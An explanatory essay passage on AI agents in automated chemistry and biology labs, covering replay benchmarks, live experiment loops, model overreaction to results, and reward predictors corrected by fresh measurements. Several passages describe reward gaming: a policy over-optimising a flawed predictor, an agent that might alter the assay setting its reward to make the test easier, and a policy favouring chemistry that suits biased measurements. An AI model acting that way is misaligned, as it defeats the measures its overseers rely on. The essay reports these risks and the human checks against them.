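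Replay can score only what somebody has already measured, so it has no result to look up when a policy proposes a molecule that nobody has made. Lee and colleagues' software blocked every combination missing from their catalogue. A policy might learn general habits from replay and apply them to new molecules, as it might with an answer key, but only new measurements could show whether it had.

A good score in replay may also come from prior knowledge. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) includes a replay of 5,760 reactions screened by Pfizer and lets an agent look at 192 of them. The benchmark uses a fixed set of starting materials because, with some sets, a model that made no measurements ranked the reactions better than the reference method typically did.

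To pass this test, the agent must pick 192 reactions, and at least 32 of them must use one of the best 24 of the 384 conditions tried on their starting materials. Random choice would find about 12. The agent must also deliver a predictor that ranks reactions well. The two goals conflict because a predictor also needs to learn from failed reactions, which chemists seldom publish. When the designers fitted their standard predictor to the 192 best reactions, it failed the ranking test.

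### Live loops

In a live loop, somebody runs new experiments after each round of proposals. The AI company OpenAI and the chemistry company Molecule.one announced such a loop in June 2026. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, GPT-5.4 chose a reaction that medicinal chemists often need but struggle to run reliably, and suggested that adding a mild oxidant would help. Molecule.one's system, Maria, turned this into detailed plans and ran 10,080 reactions in an automated laboratory over two rounds. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 per cent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 per cent. When chemists repeated some of the reactions by hand, 11 of 14 pairs of ingredients gave better yields than before.

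Molecule.one's next project, with Google, shows how a loop can recover from a bad start. It began on 2 October 2026, according to 科技迷M, and paired Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. Within three days, the system proposed joining two common building blocks with a carbon–carbon bond by removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule, with every step in one container. Ten days into the project, Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan.

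The robots ran 384 experiments, and almost none removed the nitrogen atom. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that chemists ran further checks and found that two ingredients present in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI system had foreseen. The one experiment that worked had avoided this incompatibility. The chemists and the AI system replaced one of the two ingredients and changed some other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven succeeded. By 1 November the reaction worked with a broad range of starting materials.

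The first round was four times as large as the second but much less informative. If each result counts only as a success or a failure, the first round, with 1 success in 384, can carry about 10 bits of information, and the second, with 37 successes in 96, can carry about 92. Running the first plan on ten plates instead of one would hardly have helped, because nearly all the wells would have shared the same fault. A chemist's analysis of the products did help, because it explained the failures.

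Before the test, the experts and a leading model all failed to recognise the flaw, so the argument's third premise was true of the 384 proposals in October. It stopped being true once the laboratory had the results.

Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs robotic laboratories, worked with OpenAI on protein synthesis. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's founder Jason Kelly credits a reasoning model with beating the state of the art by 40 per cent. He attributes this to running experiments around the clock and sharing data among about a hundred hypotheses, not to the model being smarter than scientists. The page doesn't specify which quantity improved.

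*Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) describes GALILEO, a system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible treatments. Robots and people tested its designs over five rounds, and the measurements changed the next designs and sometimes the choice of assay. The researchers also distilled the results into a written design rule, which later projects can reuse without any change to a model's parameters.

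In all four projects, the reported results guided the next proposals through the model's context or through decisions by the people running the project. None of the accounts describes using the measurements to update the language model. The projects are therefore evidence that laboratory results can improve a chemical procedure or a set of designs, but not that they can improve the model.

### How well models use results

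An agent may beat random selection by using prior knowledge rather than laboratory results. Owkin's *towards ai scientists that learn from the lab* reports that agents given results after each round found 166 to 185 per cent more relevant genes than random selection. Some of that advantage would probably remain without the results, since textbooks already link many genes to particular traits. A fairer test compares the same system with and without the results. In one of Edwards and colleagues' screens, AssayFormer found 11 hits in its fourth round with the earlier results and 7 without them.

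AssayFormer was trained specifically to adapt to experimental feedback, while language models usually aren't. Edwards and colleagues write that recent studies disagree about whether language models can do this reliably. Their best system used a language model for the first three rounds, when there were few results to learn from, and AssayFormer for the other seven. This combination did better than either model alone, which fits the idea that language models have useful prior knowledge but learn less from new data.

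Studies disagree about whether models respond too little or too much to new results. Leash says that leading models in Minos persisted with unproductive experiments and failed to change strategy when results contradicted their assumptions. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model it tested overreacted to new data.

The second study relied on the principle that nobody should be able to predict which way a rational belief will move next. If a model's confidence in a family of molecules jumps to 80 per cent after each good result and then usually drifts back to 50, an observer could predict the drift, so the jump was too large. The models also chose experiments that matched their stated beliefs, so the overreaction wasn't just dramatic wording.

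Both findings could be right, because the tasks were different and a model might stick to a broad strategy too long while overreacting to individual readings. The evidence for overreaction is somewhat stronger, since the claim about Minos comes from a company that sells a fix for the problem it describes.

A model's prior expectations can also outweigh the details of a particular case. In *Crucible* (2026), a test of AI agents on chemistry tasks, the model GLM-5.3 dismissed as speculative the idea that an additive would poison a catalyst, and predicted a yield of 80 per cent. The measured yield was 0.5 per cent. Across models, only one of 140 predictions for reactions with yields below 20 per cent came within 10 percentage points of the measured yield, and every model's average prediction was too high. Training on text in which chemists mostly report their successes would produce this kind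 of error, although other causes are possible.

Overreaction does the most harm when measurements are noisy. Suppose that one molecule in 100 binds, and that an assay gives a high reading for 90 per cent of binders and 5 per cent of non-binders. On a plate of 384 molecules, about 22 will read high, but only three or four of those will be real binders. Testing the 22 again, with the same error rates, leaves about four with high readings, about three of which are real binders.

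| | High readings | Share that really bind |
|---|---|---|
| After one test | 22 | 15% |
| After a second test of those 22 | 4 | 77% |

The repeat takes less than 6 per cent of a plate, so it is clearly worth doing here, but each repeat uses a well that could have held a new molecule. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) studied how language-model agents choose between repeating a measurement and making a new one, using two sets of real protein measurements and an artificial one, and concluded that the agents misallocate their measurements. In replayed experiments on a single plate, however, an agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) concentrated on the most promising wells when it could measure only a few and spread its choices more widely when it could measure more.

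Some failures are simpler and may disappear as models improve. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) let agents buy experiments in a simulated search for drug targets. Agents misread the format of the results in 11 per cent of the runs where results arrived. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did so in 9 of 18 runs, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5 did so in none of 39.

### Predictors corrected by fresh measurements

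Using laboratory results directly as rewards takes a great many experiments. Researchers can run fewer by measuring a few proposals, building a predictor from the results and rewarding the policy for high predictions. The danger is that the policy over-optimises the predicted score. In earlier experiments, over-optimisation made some molecular and human-preference scores useless.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to limit the cost of experiments. Their experiments ran on computers rather than in a laboratory. The policy proposed a change to how a small language model learns, and each experiment trained that model and measured whether its loss fell. One run can take 45 hours on an advanced chip. A modest course of reinforcement learning would need 25,600 runs, which would cost more than $16 million.

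The researchers instead ran 100 experiments and gave the results to GPT-6 Sol, which then predicted how much each new proposal would help. They used the predictions of this "research world model" as the reward for a policy with 27 billion parameters. This combines two of the three ways of using results, because the measurements enter the predictor's context and its predictions change the policy.

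To limit how far the policy could exploit the predictor's errors, Lin and colleagues periodically paused training, ran the proposals the predictor rated highest, and added the true results to the predictor's context.

These corrections made the predictor much more accurate by the end of training, as measured by how often it put two of the policy's current proposals in the right order. Without corrections, its accuracy fell from 72 per cent early in training to 37 per cent at the end. That is worse than chance, so by then the reward was pushing the policy in the wrong direction more often than not. With four rounds of corrections, accuracy at the end was 61 per cent.

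One case shows how the decline happened. The predictor forecast that a certain change would help one type of model, but the change harmed it. The change's share of the policy's proposals for that type rose from 30 to 79 per cent without corrections and fell to 8 per cent with them.

On the researchers' main measure, the original policy's proposals made models worse by an average of 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. After training, its proposals improved models by an average of 17.1 thousandths, compared with 6.2 for GPT-6 Sol. The trained policy had used only 200 real runs, while GPT-6 Sol had 300 real results in its context. About 39 per cent of the trained policy's proposals still made models worse, compared with 30 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's, so its higher average came from larger improvements.

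The gain depended on both how many proposals the researchers measured and which ones. When they applied the same number of corrections to randomly chosen proposals, the average gain was only 10.8. A random sample can miss the overrated proposals that training is about to reinforce.

The method should suit some laboratory work much better than clinical trials. Two hundred binding measurements would fit on one 384-well plate, and running them in four batches would take days. Two hundred phase 2 trials, at an average cost of $21 million each, would cost $4.2 billion, and running them in four successive batches would take more than 11 years. A predictor of clinical success would therefore have to learn mainly from old trials, and new results would arrive too slowly to correct it when the policy started proposing new kinds of drug.

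### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, which can reward a strategy that no human rater would have appreciated. The one experiment in 384 that worked is a small example, since it was identified by measuring the results, though no reader of the plan had picked it out.

Yang and colleagues make the related argument that feedback from experiments differs in kind from more scientific text, because the model can't control what it observes. A surprising result can come from a bad theory, a faulty instrument or a poorly posed question, and a system has to work out which.

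An obvious objection is that laboratory experiments are too slow and expensive. The Google project ran 487 automated experiments in a month. At that rate, collecting the 320,000 verdicts used in the Thinking Machines mathematics experiment would take 55 years. The earlier project with OpenAI ran 10,080 reactions, so 32 projects of that size would be enough. Laboratories can therefore supply rewards on a useful scale for quick, standard reactions if somebody pays for them, but this conclusion doesn't extend to slow or unusual tests.

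Delay is harder to reduce by spending money. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials, which can't be done overnight. They think this wait may slow any self-improvement by AI.

As with human judges, consistent measurement errors do more harm than random noise. Molecule.one's chief executive told R&D World that yields measured in its tiny reaction wells tend to be lower than those from larger runs. Group-relative training would cancel this shift if it were the same for every reaction, but if it is larger for some reactions than others, a policy could learn to favour chemistry that suits tiny wells.

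Safety sets a further limit, because learning from experience means trying things with unknown results. A failed reaction can release a toxic gas and a failed treatment can injure a patient, whereas a failed proof only wastes computing time. AI agents are nonetheless getting more control over equipment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common interface through which agents can run several laboratory instruments in parallel and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. Anthropic released the interface first to a small group of laboratories and manufacturers, partly to work with them on safety evaluations for such agents.

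### What people still decide

In the OpenAI project, scientists wrote the prompts, approved and corrected the experiments, repeated the key reactions by hand and wrote the paper. The Google team asked for a new reaction that would work in one container, to keep costs down. Its chemists diagnosed the failure and found that the AI system had misread some of the papers it cited.

People also control the test. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that designed short strands of DNA to bind proteins. After a disappointing second round, the agents worked out what had gone wrong and redesigned the next set. They also recommended changes to the assay, including the solution in which the strands bind, but the researchers kept that solution the same for all three rounds. If an agent could change the assay that determined its reward, it might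 raise its score by making the test easier.

The choice of measurement matters most, because training optimizes whatever is measured. In their reactor experiment, Lee and colleagues based part of the reward on how close a design came to a required level of reactivity. When they removed that part, the training procedure worked as well as before but optimized a different objective, and four of five runs ended up producing layouts with no absorbing rods.

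Drug research also requires a choice of what to measure, with less certainty about which measurement is right. Broad Institute's *Which three-drug combination most strongly reduces LOXIMVI melanoma viability after 72 hours?* is an open contest in which an automated laboratory tests each entry on a line of skin cancer cells. The combination that leaves the fewest living cells ranks highest. An earlier pilot measured viability after 16 hours and used fewer drugs, and the same combination could rank differently in the two versions. A mixture that kills every kind of human cell would do very well in either, but doctors could not give it to patients. The organisers could add a test on healthy cells, but they would then have to decide how much harm to those cells is acceptable for a given effect on the cancer, which an assay cannot determine.
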